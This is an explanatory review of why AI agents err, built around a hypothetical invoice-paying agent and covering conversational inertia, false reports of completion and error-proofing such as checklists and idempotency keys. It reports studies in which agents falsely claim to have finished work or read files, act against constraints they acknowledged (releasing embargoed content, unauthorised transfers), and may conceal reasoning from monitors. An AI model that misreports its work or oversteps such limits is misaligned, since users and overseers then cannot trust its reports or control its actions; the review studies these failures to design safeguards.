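A language model given a few worked examples will usually continue in the same way, which is useful when the examples are good. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that this ability works against agents, because an agent's context is full of its own earlier responses and the model treats them as examples to imitate. They call this effect conversational inertia.

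Part of their evidence comes from attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier text. As the agent wrote a new response, its attention to previous responses formed a diagonal pattern, which suggests that it was matching them position by position. This pattern appeared alongside imitation, but that alone doesn't show that the pattern caused it.

Wan and colleagues found that, for the same state of the task, actions showed more inertia when the agent chose them with a longer context. A longer history gives the agent more information about what has worked, but also more of its own behaviour to copy.

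They used this difference to train models to prefer the response with less inertia in each state, so the researchers didn't need to know which action would succeed. Across eight agent environments and a web research task, the training reduced inertia and improved performance.

Imitation is not always an error, since ten ordinary payments are an excellent guide to the eleventh. But an agent can act out of habit without ever repeating an identical call. If it pays invoice 12 out of habit, a loop detector would let the payment through because `pay_invoice(12)` repeats no earlier call.

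### An unusual invoice at the end of the job

Suppose Norbury Print's bill, which needs the owner's approval, is the last of the twelve invoices instead of the ninth. The agent reads and pays the first eleven, and then the run ends like this.

```
read_invoice(11)   -> Orchard Cleaning, £95
pay_invoice(11)    -> paid
read_invoice(12)   -> Norbury Print, £640
pay_invoice(12)    -> paid
```

This looks like a capture error. Both routines begin with reading the invoice, and the agent has just followed the ordinary one eleven times. The routines differ at the next step, where the agent should have asked for approval.

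But an agent that had lost the approval rule would also pay this invoice, because it would still have instructions to pay all twelve. We therefore can't tell from the payment whether the habit or the general instruction caused it. Asking copies of the agent about the rule wouldn't tell us either, because an agent that can state the rule may have failed to apply it for some reason other than the eleven payments.

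In the coffee and tea simulation, the network added cream when it had lost some of its information about which drink it was making. Its training determined how much it had to lose before it slipped, so both forgetting and habit contributed to the error. This suggests that a better question about the agent is how much the eleven payments add to the risk when the rule is equally easy to find.

An experiment could vary the number of payments and the amount of other text separately, with many runs per condition. The table shows the expected rate of wrongful payments under each explanation.

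| What comes before Norbury Print's invoice | If habit is the cause | If distance from the rule is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Low | Low |
| One payment, then unrelated text as long as ten payments | Low | High |
| Eleven payments | High | High |
| Eleven payments, then the rule again | High | Low |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative. If unrelated text does as much harm as ten payments, there is no reason to suspect capture. If the agent still pays when it has just been shown the rule, forgetting is a poor explanation. A mixed result is quite possible, and the rates would then show how much each cause contributes. Researchers would also need to read the agent's written reasoning, in case it decided that the owner couldn't have meant the rule. None of the studies above made this comparison, so capture in agents is plausible but not established.

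### Keeping the two routines apart

People can avoid capture by making the two routines start differently. For example, the firm could keep Norbury Print's bills in a separate folder and give the agent a different tool for them. The altered riddles have the opposite design, because each keeps the structure and wording of the original and changes only a detail. As a simple test of this remedy, researchers could move the change to the first few words and check whether models fall back on the stock answer less often.

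The agent could also deal with Norbury Print first, before it has a pattern to follow. This takes no extra work, but the agent must then remember to come back and pay once the owner has replied. Or the harness could hand the bill to a fresh agent with a short context, which Wan and colleagues' results suggest would weaken the habit. People can't do the same, because they can't set aside a morning's practice. But a short context may also lack the record of what has already been paid, and agents repeat steps when records are missing.

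The other remedy is a clearly marked check at the point where the routines diverge. The two models of human slips have different implications for what that check must do. In Cooper and Shallice's model, extra control at the moment of choice may be enough, because the intended schema is still there to be strengthened. In Botvinick and Plaut's, the network may already have lost track of the task several steps earlier, so the check has to supply the missing information again. A check that reads "Norbury Print needs the owner's approval" should therefore work better than one that reads "Take care with the next payment." The simulated week of errands is consistent with this, as prompts that named no task more than doubled the agents' false alarms.

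Even an explicit message can fail, as the sentence about the Tower of Hanoi did. Jang and colleagues propose restating the problem automatically to keep the model from reverting to the familiar version. Before every payment, the invoice agent could similarly write down which rule applies to the supplier.

But that would probably be a bad design. The agent would write "no special rule" for the first eleven invoices, and by the twelfth the check would be part of the routine, with eleven examples of that answer to copy. A better design would have the harness compare each supplier's name with the owner's list and insert the rule only when there is a match, so that the message about Norbury Print is the first of its kind the agent sees.

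## Contradicting one's own earlier steps

In one run, the invoice agent left Norbury Print's bill unpaid but told the accountant it had paid all twelve invoices. People similarly sometimes say they have posted a letter that is still in their bag, and psychologists have found that imagining an action can lead someone to remember doing it. An agent usually has a written record of its actions, so its false reports may have other causes, including how developers train it.

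### Three kinds of contradiction

Suppose the agent decides to hold invoice 9 until the owner replies. If it pays the invoice twenty steps later although no reply has come, it has reversed its decision. If it writes "I should wait for approval" and calls `pay_invoice(9)` in the same turn, its action contradicts its reasoning. If it leaves the invoice unpaid and says it has paid, it has made a false report.

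An agent that decides not to pay a bill, then pays it after the owner approves, has changed its mind for a good reason. To tell this apart from a contradiction, an investigator can look for a new message, tool result or instruction between the decision and the action. A change can also be justified without new information, for example when the agent rereads the owner's rule and notices that it covers only bills over £500. To count contradictions, the investigator therefore has to judge the agent's reasons as well as check the order of events.

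### Remembering what one only imagined

Johnson and Raye (1981), in *Reality Monitoring*, argued that people use the qualities of a memory to judge whether it came from a real event or from something they only thought or imagined. A memory of a real event usually has more detail about sights, sounds, time and place, while a memory of an imagined one has more traces of the thinking that produced it. People also use other knowledge, so someone who knows they had no stamps can conclude that they didn't post a letter. On this account, people make errors when an imagined action is unusually vivid or a real one left little detail.

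Goff and Roediger (1998) tested this with simple actions in *Imagination Inflation for Action Events*. In the first session, people heard statements such as "break the toothpick". They carried out some of the actions, imagined carrying out others, and only heard the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined various actions, some of them new, one, three or five times. In the final session they had to say which actions came from the first session, and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

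The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to say they had performed it in the first, even if it had not come up in the first session. But small, similar actions are easy to confuse, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether someone would falsely remember a large and unusual payment.

An agent has less need than a person to guess whether it has done something or only planned to, because its context contains a result after a completed tool call but not after a plan. It could still confuse the two if a summary changed "will pay" to "paid". But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B didn't treat a proposed action as done.

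### Decisions that don't hold

Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models often guessed at a solution too early and then relied on it too much. They kept to decisions they should have changed, which is almost the opposite of reversing a decision.

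The evidence on newer models consists mostly of individual cases. Liu and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a constraint and then acted against it in AGENTABSTAIN, the set of paired tasks in which an agent should sometimes hold back. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing but still sent unauthorised transfers of $500. When the reason to hold back emerged during the run, 74% of the failures came after that reason had appeared in a tool result the agent received.

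Some agents changed course for a good reason but too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should not have taken an action, it took the action and then claimed it hadn't. This is the reverse of the invoice agent's false report, and it could do more harm, because the user has no reason to check for an action to undo.

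Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's system card for that model (the developer's report on its pre-release tests), mentions a case where the model kept trying to use a plausible function after the user had corrected it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. This is only indirect evidence about reversals, because an agent can ignore a constraint it never decided to follow. To measure reversals, researchers would need to have an agent make a decision, work on other things for a long time, and then face the same choice with no new reason to change its mind.

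### When reasoning and action disagree

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated agent runs, includes a clear case of an action that contradicts the reasoning before it. The agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code printed the task and never made the call.

Such mismatches may be rarer than some counts suggest. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared models' stated decisions with the actions they took, which included calling and raising. When a program searched free text for the decision, it found mismatches in 26.4% of cases for a Claude Haiku model and 22.0% for a Gemini Flash-Lite model. When the models had to mark their decision with a tag, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. In the free text, the program had often mistaken an action the model had considered and rejected for its decision.

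A model can also judge correctly that an action is necessary and then not take it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested this on tasks that always required an outside tool. In the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning, recognising the need for a tool but not calling it was 42.6 percentage points more common than calling it without recognising the need. In the reasoning version the difference was 2.0 points, so writing out its reasoning seems to help a model act on what it has recognised.

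But a model's reasoning can also lead it away from the facts. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small Qwen models on pairs of histories, with a file locked in one and unlocked in the other. When the researchers added reasoning written for the unlocked version to the locked one, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs.

In a harder version, the file's status changed along the way, and the model had to work out whether it was currently locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file only when it was unlocked in 37 pairs, and only when it was locked in 4 pairs. With the reasoning swapped, those counts became 4 and 39. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in simple grid worlds, where agents' actions followed reasoning that the researchers had transplanted from other decisions.

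An agent may therefore contradict its record because it is following its own mistaken reasoning. If the invoice agent wrongly writes that the owner has approved Norbury Print, it will probably pay the invoice. Comparing the payment with the agent's reasoning would not reveal the error, so a check has to compare the payment with the owner's messages.

### Invented results and assumed success

Agents also report results that no tool returned. Barke and colleagues have a category for cases where an agent adds, removes or alters information without any basis in what it has seen. By their percentages, this was the critical failure in 17 of their 170 failed runs. The category also includes leaving out relevant facts, so it is broader than invented tool results.

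*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked for invented tool use in the wrong answers of 13 models. By its main measure, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small open model. Much of the problem came from the harness. The proprietary models had 469 wrong runs without a tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written an action and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action, so the answer contained a result the model had predicted instead of the tool's output.

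The model wrote its answer before there was any result to remember, so no memory was involved, even though this looks like remembering an imagined action. The interface also had a large effect, as Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format.

In other cases, the agent makes a real tool call and assumes it worked. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a test in a simulated company, where an agent had to send passwords to several coworkers. After messaging Mike, it tried to open a conversation with Mark, but the attempt failed and the screen still showed Mike's conversation. The agent then sent Mark's information to Mike. It could see evidence of the failure, so here too the record alone didn't prevent the error.

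### How often agents falsely report success

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion as one where the agent did not complete the task but states in its final report that it did. Both are yes-or-no judgements. An agent that admits failure has reported honestly, so a model can have a low rate of false reports and still perform its tasks poorly.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and said they had succeeded in 616 of them (36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations). GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, did so in 79%. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

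These figures may overstate how often agents contradict their own actions, because a program labelled each failed conversation by the wording of the agent's last message. If an agent refunded the wrong order and truthfully said it had made a refund, the program could count this as a false success.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoid this problem by comparing agents' reports with logs of what the agents did. They asked coding agents to review files, such as the code of a billing service or mathematical proofs, and to report how they had chosen what to read. A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result. All the files in a task fitted within each model's context window.

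Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. The table gives results for some of the twelve models as percentages of each model's runs.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
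|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| All twelve models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it did not mention the gap in more than half of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from only 40 runs.

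The files contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have reported, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the number of files they read. But when a review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

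Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to agents in general. They made the tasks long and demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. This may explain why Anthropic's testing gave a much lower figure for Claude Fable 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog post about the model's system card, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

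Later models seem to have improved further. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely report that it has completed a task. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, though this measure covers much more than false reports. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which had agents handle objects with a robot, the agent running on Astra still claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two agents running on Claude Opus did so in 26.8% and 34.2% of theirs.

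### Confusion, training or deception

The agent may be mistaking a plan in its context for a completed action. If so, it would give the same account whenever someone asked. It should also sometimes make the opposite error and treat finished work as unfinished.

Some agents fail to recognise their own success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical spaces, the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Agents in the study also reported success before making any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and their behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which.

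Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the false file reviews, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent might easily lose track of one missed file, but confusion is less likely to explain overlooking most of them.

A second explanation is that training rewards reports of success. If a grader sees only the final message, or is easily persuaded by it, a model can earn a reward by claiming the work is done. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the problem could also arise with a grader that makes no errors. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, training never teaches it to put doing the work ahead of saying that it is done. The problem would appear only later, when the model cuts short a tedious job and still reports it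 as finished.

They didn't test either version, but they cite OpenAI's finding that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reduced the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The explanation could still be right, because the new training may not have covered long jobs that are possible but tedious.

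Advani's results fit less well with the explanation that agents make false claims to avoid laborious work. If that were the cause, false claims should be more common on hard tasks. On AppWorld, the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. But those models were older, and agents may notice failure more easily on hard tasks.

A false report is deceptive only if the model has information that the report is false and makes it in order to mislead the reader. If copies of the invoice agent, restored to just before its final message, answer that invoice 9 is still unpaid, the agent was probably not confused. But it could still have learned to write cheerful closing messages regardless of the facts, without aiming to mislead the accountant. The evidence for deception would be stronger if the agent made the false report less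 often when it had reason to expect the accountant to check the bank.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not settle whether a false report is deceptive. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, which *MCAIR* uses to monitor and correct false reports. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of concealment during forbidden actions, even when the written reasoning contained none. These findings make deception a serious possibility in some cases, but they don't show that it is usually the cause of false reports of completion.

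An experiment with broken tools suggests that many of agents' false reports don't come from a general tendency to hide failures. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) had models call tools that never returned a usable answer. With instructions like those of a deployed agent, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool's reply had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value was empty, corrupted or otherwise useless, the rate rose as high as 45.3%. A model that generally hid failures would probably have hidden some of the explicit errors too, although it might lie only when the failure is harder to spot.

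Training that rewards the appearance of success best explains the false file reviews, though some invented results come from the harness. To establish how much training contributes, researchers would have to run experiments that change the reward and keep the tasks the same.

### Checking the world before reporting

A person who isn't sure whether they posted a letter can look in their bag. Likewise, the invoice agent could read the bank's ledger before writing to the accountant. None of these studies compared agents on the same jobs with and without such a final check, so its effect on false reports is unknown. Several results are relevant to how to design it, though.

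The most encouraging result is from Advani's customer service tests, where agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani treats this explanation for the lower rate as a hypothesis, because only telecom allowed such checks and it differed from the airline and retail tasks in other ways. It also concerns a check by someone other than the agent.

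Giving an agent access to the facts doesn't always stop it from falsely claiming success. The robot agents could see camera images of their work and still claimed success after failing. In AppWorld, false successes typically followed many calls that read information and none that changed anything. A useful check has to look for something that would be different if the action had failed, which for invoice 9 is a payment to Norbury Print in the ledger.

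A tool's reply also has to make a failure obvious. Sethi and colleagues compared several defensive prompts and concluded that their effect depended on whether the failure had an explicit name. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. If the ledger returns an empty list with the status "ok", the agent might still report a payment. A reply of "no payment found for invoice 9" would be safer.

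Another remedy is to require a tool result for every claim. *AgentAM* (2026), which describes an agent for a metal 3D-printing process, tested a filter meant to block made-up results. In a baseline where the model called no tool, 80.4% of runs contained an invented tool call written as text. The filter blocked every answer that contained one, and 93% of the answers to questions that asked for the prediction tool's values. With a more neutral prompt, the model stopped writing fake tool calls but still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings in 90% of its answers to questions that asked for the tool's values. The filter blocked only 12% of all answers under that prompt. It searched for the typical form of an invented value and did not check whether the value was true.

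The harness can check reported payments directly if the agent gives the bank's reference number for each one. The harness would look up the number and compare the supplier and amount. This would catch an invented payment to Norbury Print, but not a vague claim such as "everything is paid", which includes no reference number.

The harness should therefore start from the folder of invoices, as Smyth and colleagues started from the list of files, and look for a payment matching each one. It could then write that part of the email itself, stating that eleven invoices have been paid and invoice 9 is awaiting approval.

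## Checklists, blocks and second checks

Having the harness write part of the accountant's email is an example of error-proofing. Error-proofing means changing a task so that an error becomes impossible, harmless or obvious, instead of asking whoever does the task to be more careful. Engineers have error-proofed factories, cockpits and hospital wards for decades, and several of their devices have close counterparts in software. But each device depends on an assumption about why people make mistakes, and an agent may not make mistakes for the same reason.

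### Making the error impossible

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman describes three kinds of forcing function, a design that prevents the next step until the person has done a required one. An interlock enforces an order, as in a microwave oven that won't run with its door open. A lock-in prevents people from stopping too early, as when a word processor won't close until the user decides what to do with unsaved work. A lockout keeps people away from something dangerous, like a gate across the stairs to a basement.

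For the invoice agent, an interlock would reject `pay_invoice(9)` until the owner's approval is on file. A lock-in would keep the run from ending before the accountant's email has gone out. A lockout would give the agent no tool for paying suppliers outside the owner's list.

The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo called his version of the idea poka-yoke, roughly "mistake-proofing". In one factory he advised, workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the switch was incomplete. The dish reveals a missing spring whether the worker was tired, distracted or badly trained. Error-proofing is attractive for agents too, because their errors also have several possible causes.

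Safety specialists often rank remedies by how little they rely on people's attention. Forcing functions and automation are at the top, and training and appeals to be careful are near the bottom. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey study, cites the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' version, which places checklists and double checks fourth of seven. The ranking rests largely on engineering judgement, because few trials compare remedies from different levels against the same error.

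*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for agents that fit the ranking. Better prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6%, and structural changes, such as a program that controls when a run may end, improved it by up to 53%. But these are best cases from separate experiments, so they are weak evidence of how much better one kind of remedy is than the other.

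### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item list at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients operated on before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 operated on afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications during the hospital stay from 11.0% to 7.0%.

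The Canadian province of Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed.

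One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without really using it. Lucian Leape of Harvard argued in an editorial that the hospitals' reports of nearly perfect compliance were implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A team can tick every box at the end of an operation without having checked anything. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, take a similar view of the uneven results. They describe a twelve-part programme in South Carolina that aimed to change how surgical teams behave as well as giving them a list.

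Another explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved at those hospitals in the same year. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues found after it. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a Chilean hospital where the odds of death fell by almost 30%, suggests that the list helps most where standards of care still need to improve.

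Later studies haven't settled the dispute. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, includes a study of all Scottish acute hospitals in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6%. Patients who had no surgery showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in care is a less likely cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, and other parts of the programme may have caused some of the fall. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found benefits in some hospitals and none in others. A modest benefit that depends on how teams use the list would fit most of these results.

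Haynes and colleagues designed their checklist partly to improve communication within the team. It gives a junior nurse a routine moment to speak up to a senior surgeon. An agent working alone has no colleagues to consult or defer to, so it can't benefit in this way. A checklist could still help it remember steps, but the surgical studies don't measure that effect separately.

### Checks that nobody carries out

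Pilots have used checklists for much longer. A crew usually sets up the aircraft from memory, then reads the list to confirm the setup. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes crews taking shortcuts, such as reading out several items at once. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), based on observations made during airline flights, reports that pilots sometimes gave the right answer to an item without looking at the instrument, or looked and saw what they expected to see. After hundreds of flights on which the flaps were set correctly, pilots can say "flaps set" out of habit, without checking.

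A checklist depends on a fresh second look, which people gradually stop taking as checking becomes a habit. An agent doesn't carry this habit from one job to the next, because every run starts from the same model. Within a run, though, it may copy its earlier answers, so one check at the end of the job should be safer than twelve identical ones.

Agents can also tick boxes without doing the work, as the coding agents did when they claimed to have read files they had never opened. Having a program go through the list instead avoids this problem. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested two such checks on small models that had to look things up with tools and report a total. The first recalculated the total from the results the agent had received, and caught 60% of failed runs. The second checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required,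 and together they caught 96%. Neither check flagged any of the 63 successful runs.

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures from the same set of runs, which would inflate the result. But the same checks, unchanged, caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs, again with no false alarms. The second check is essentially a checklist that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. It suits the invoice job because the owner can list the required steps in advance, but it wouldn't suit a research task, where nobody knows beforehand which searches the agent will need.

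Dubey also tested what to do when a check fails, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a checklist for agents. The program returned 55 failed runs to the last point where the agent was gathering facts and let the agent try again. With no further help, the agent succeeded 16% of the time. Telling it to check its work again raised this to 36%, and naming the failed check raised it to 45%. Only the 45% rate is clearly better than a plain retry after allowing for the number of methods tested. Supplying the values as well brought the rate back to 36%, so the agent was not just copying the right answer.

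For the invoice agent, this favours a message such as "the required email to the accountant is missing" over "please review your work". These results don't show how a current frontier model would respond to either message.

### Scanners and cash machines

Bar codes on medicines let a computer, instead of a nurse, compare the drug with the patient's prescription. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the computer warns the nurse if there is a mismatch. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, had observers watch nurses give over 14,000 doses at one American hospital. Leaving aside errors of timing, nurses made errors with 11.5% of doses on wards without the system and 6.8% on wards with it. The hospital didn't assign wards to the system at random, but the observers recorded errors directly, which makes this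 better evidence than counts of reported errors.

Scanning protects against people confusing similar names or seeing what they expect to see. An agent may also confuse similar names, since it can pick the wrong supplier from a list of similar ones. Like the scanner, the harness can compare the supplier, amount and account number in each payment with those on the invoice.

Nurses also find ways around scanners. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) lists 15, including scanning a copy of a wristband kept away from the patient. An agent that can run any command on a computer might likewise reach the bank without using the checked tool, so the block is safer in the payment service than in a program the agent can bypass.

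Cash machines that return the card before the money rely on a different assumption, that people walk away once they have what they came for. An agent's closing message ends its run in a similar way. A lock-in that blocks this message until the accountant's email is sent works whatever made the agent skip the email, but it can also keep an agent running when it has a good reason to stop. If the mail server is down, the agent needs another permitted way to finish, such as reporting to the owner that the email hasn't been sent.

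### Paying invoice 7 exactly once

Suppose the agent calls `pay_invoice(7)` and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the request never reached the bank, the request is still waiting in a queue, or the bank paid and its reply was lost.

Software engineers deal with this by attaching an identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the original result without moving any more money.

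```
pay_invoice(7, key="invoice-7")    -> timed out
pay_invoice(7, key="invoice-7")    -> paid, receipt 5512
```

The bank has now made exactly one payment in all three cases. If the first request was still in the queue, it has no effect when it arrives, because the bank has already processed a request with the same key. The key makes the second request harmless, whereas a forcing function would have prevented it.

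Without a key, the natural remedy is to look in the bank's ledger and pay again only if the payment isn't there. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no such policy is safe unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. Suppose an agent keeps checking and pays again after ten minutes if it finds nothing. This is the right thing to do if the first request was lost. But if the request is in a queue and will go through after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten minutes, so it pays again, and the first payment goes through a minute later. Waiting longer before paying again doesn't prevent this, because the request could be delayed even longer. If the agent always finishes the job within time *T* when the request was lost, and the ledger shows payments after a lag of λ, any delay longer than *T* + λ produces a double payment.

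Li then tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and other tasks, and made some requests go wrong. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs, because the agent saw a single success and had no reason to check.

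At first only a few of the services accepted keys. Li then changed the services so that every action that could do harm if repeated accepted a key. The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicate, for four of the models combined.

| What went wrong | Few actions accept keys | All such actions accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | 9 | 4 |
| Action done, server reports an error | 21 | 6 |
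| Half of a batch done, then a timeout | 25 | 0 |
| Request still on its way | 61 | 9 |
| Request delivered twice | 74 | 7 |

The agents used keys in 98% of runs without any special instruction. Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Waiting was a poor substitute for keys when delays varied widely. A harness that waited up to an hour before checking got the action done exactly once in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. A harness that attached the keys itself did so in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half on average.

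The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. None of the 432 late-request cases in which the agent reused the original key produced a duplicate. The harness should therefore create the key itself.

### Choosing the key

A key works only if two requests that mean the same thing have the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action, its inputs and the time period. That suits a retry a few seconds later. But if a new agent takes over the invoice job on Wednesday, its request to pay invoice 7 will have a different key from Tuesday's, and the bank will pay again. A key made from the supplier's name and invoice number would be the same on both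 days. It would also block the second payment when an agent tries to pay twice even though the first payment is one line above in its context.

The bank also has to store the key long enough to catch repeats. By default, the system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) returns the saved result for repeats within 24 hours and treats later ones as new requests.

A key that lasts longer can block a payment the owner wants. If the firm has agreed to pay invoice 7 in two equal instalments, each instalment needs its own key. Otherwise the bank will answer the second request with the first receipt, and the agent will wrongly conclude that both have been paid.

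Keys also protect only the interfaces that require them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in the interface for agents' tools. In the tool interface, a request to complete a purchase was valid without a key, and in the paper's formal model, replaying such a request could repeat both the payment and the order.

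Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combine keys with a check before each retry, and found fewer duplicates at a similar rate of task success in 300 runs. But their comparison favored the method, because they told the comparison agent to retry failed calls directly and not to use keys. The strong models in Li's tests rarely did this without being told to.

### When protection makes things worse

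Li's experiments also test the ranking of remedies more fairly, because they try both advice and system changes on the same faults. Five sentences of advice about reliability made almost no difference to the stronger models and raised the weakest model's rate of doing everything exactly once from 59% to 67%. Changing the services helped far more, which fits the ranking, but the most harmful measure in the study was also a system change. When the software under the agent automatically retried failed requests, the exactly-once rate fell from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated actions before the model had seen that anything was wrong.

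Instructions also helped somewhat. Each task ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When that sentence was removed, duplicates from requests still on their way rose from 58% to 71% among six models.

A safeguard can also make an agent less cautious. Li added a layer that notified the agent that any identical retry would be checked first. Among runs where a request was still on its way, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 12% without this notification and 3% with it. Its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect a request still in the queue.

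The result was similar when the service itself let agents look up their actions. The stronger models duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the operator, who had the right answer. A slow-updating ledger may therefore be worse for the invoice agent than no ledger, unless the agent also has clear information about the delay.

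### Asking before acting

Confirmation steps are meant to catch an error just before it becomes permanent. But Norman pointed out that someone who has just asked a computer to delete a file will confirm the deletion because they do want to delete something, and may not notice that it is the wrong file. With practice, people come to confirm automatically as part of deleting a file.

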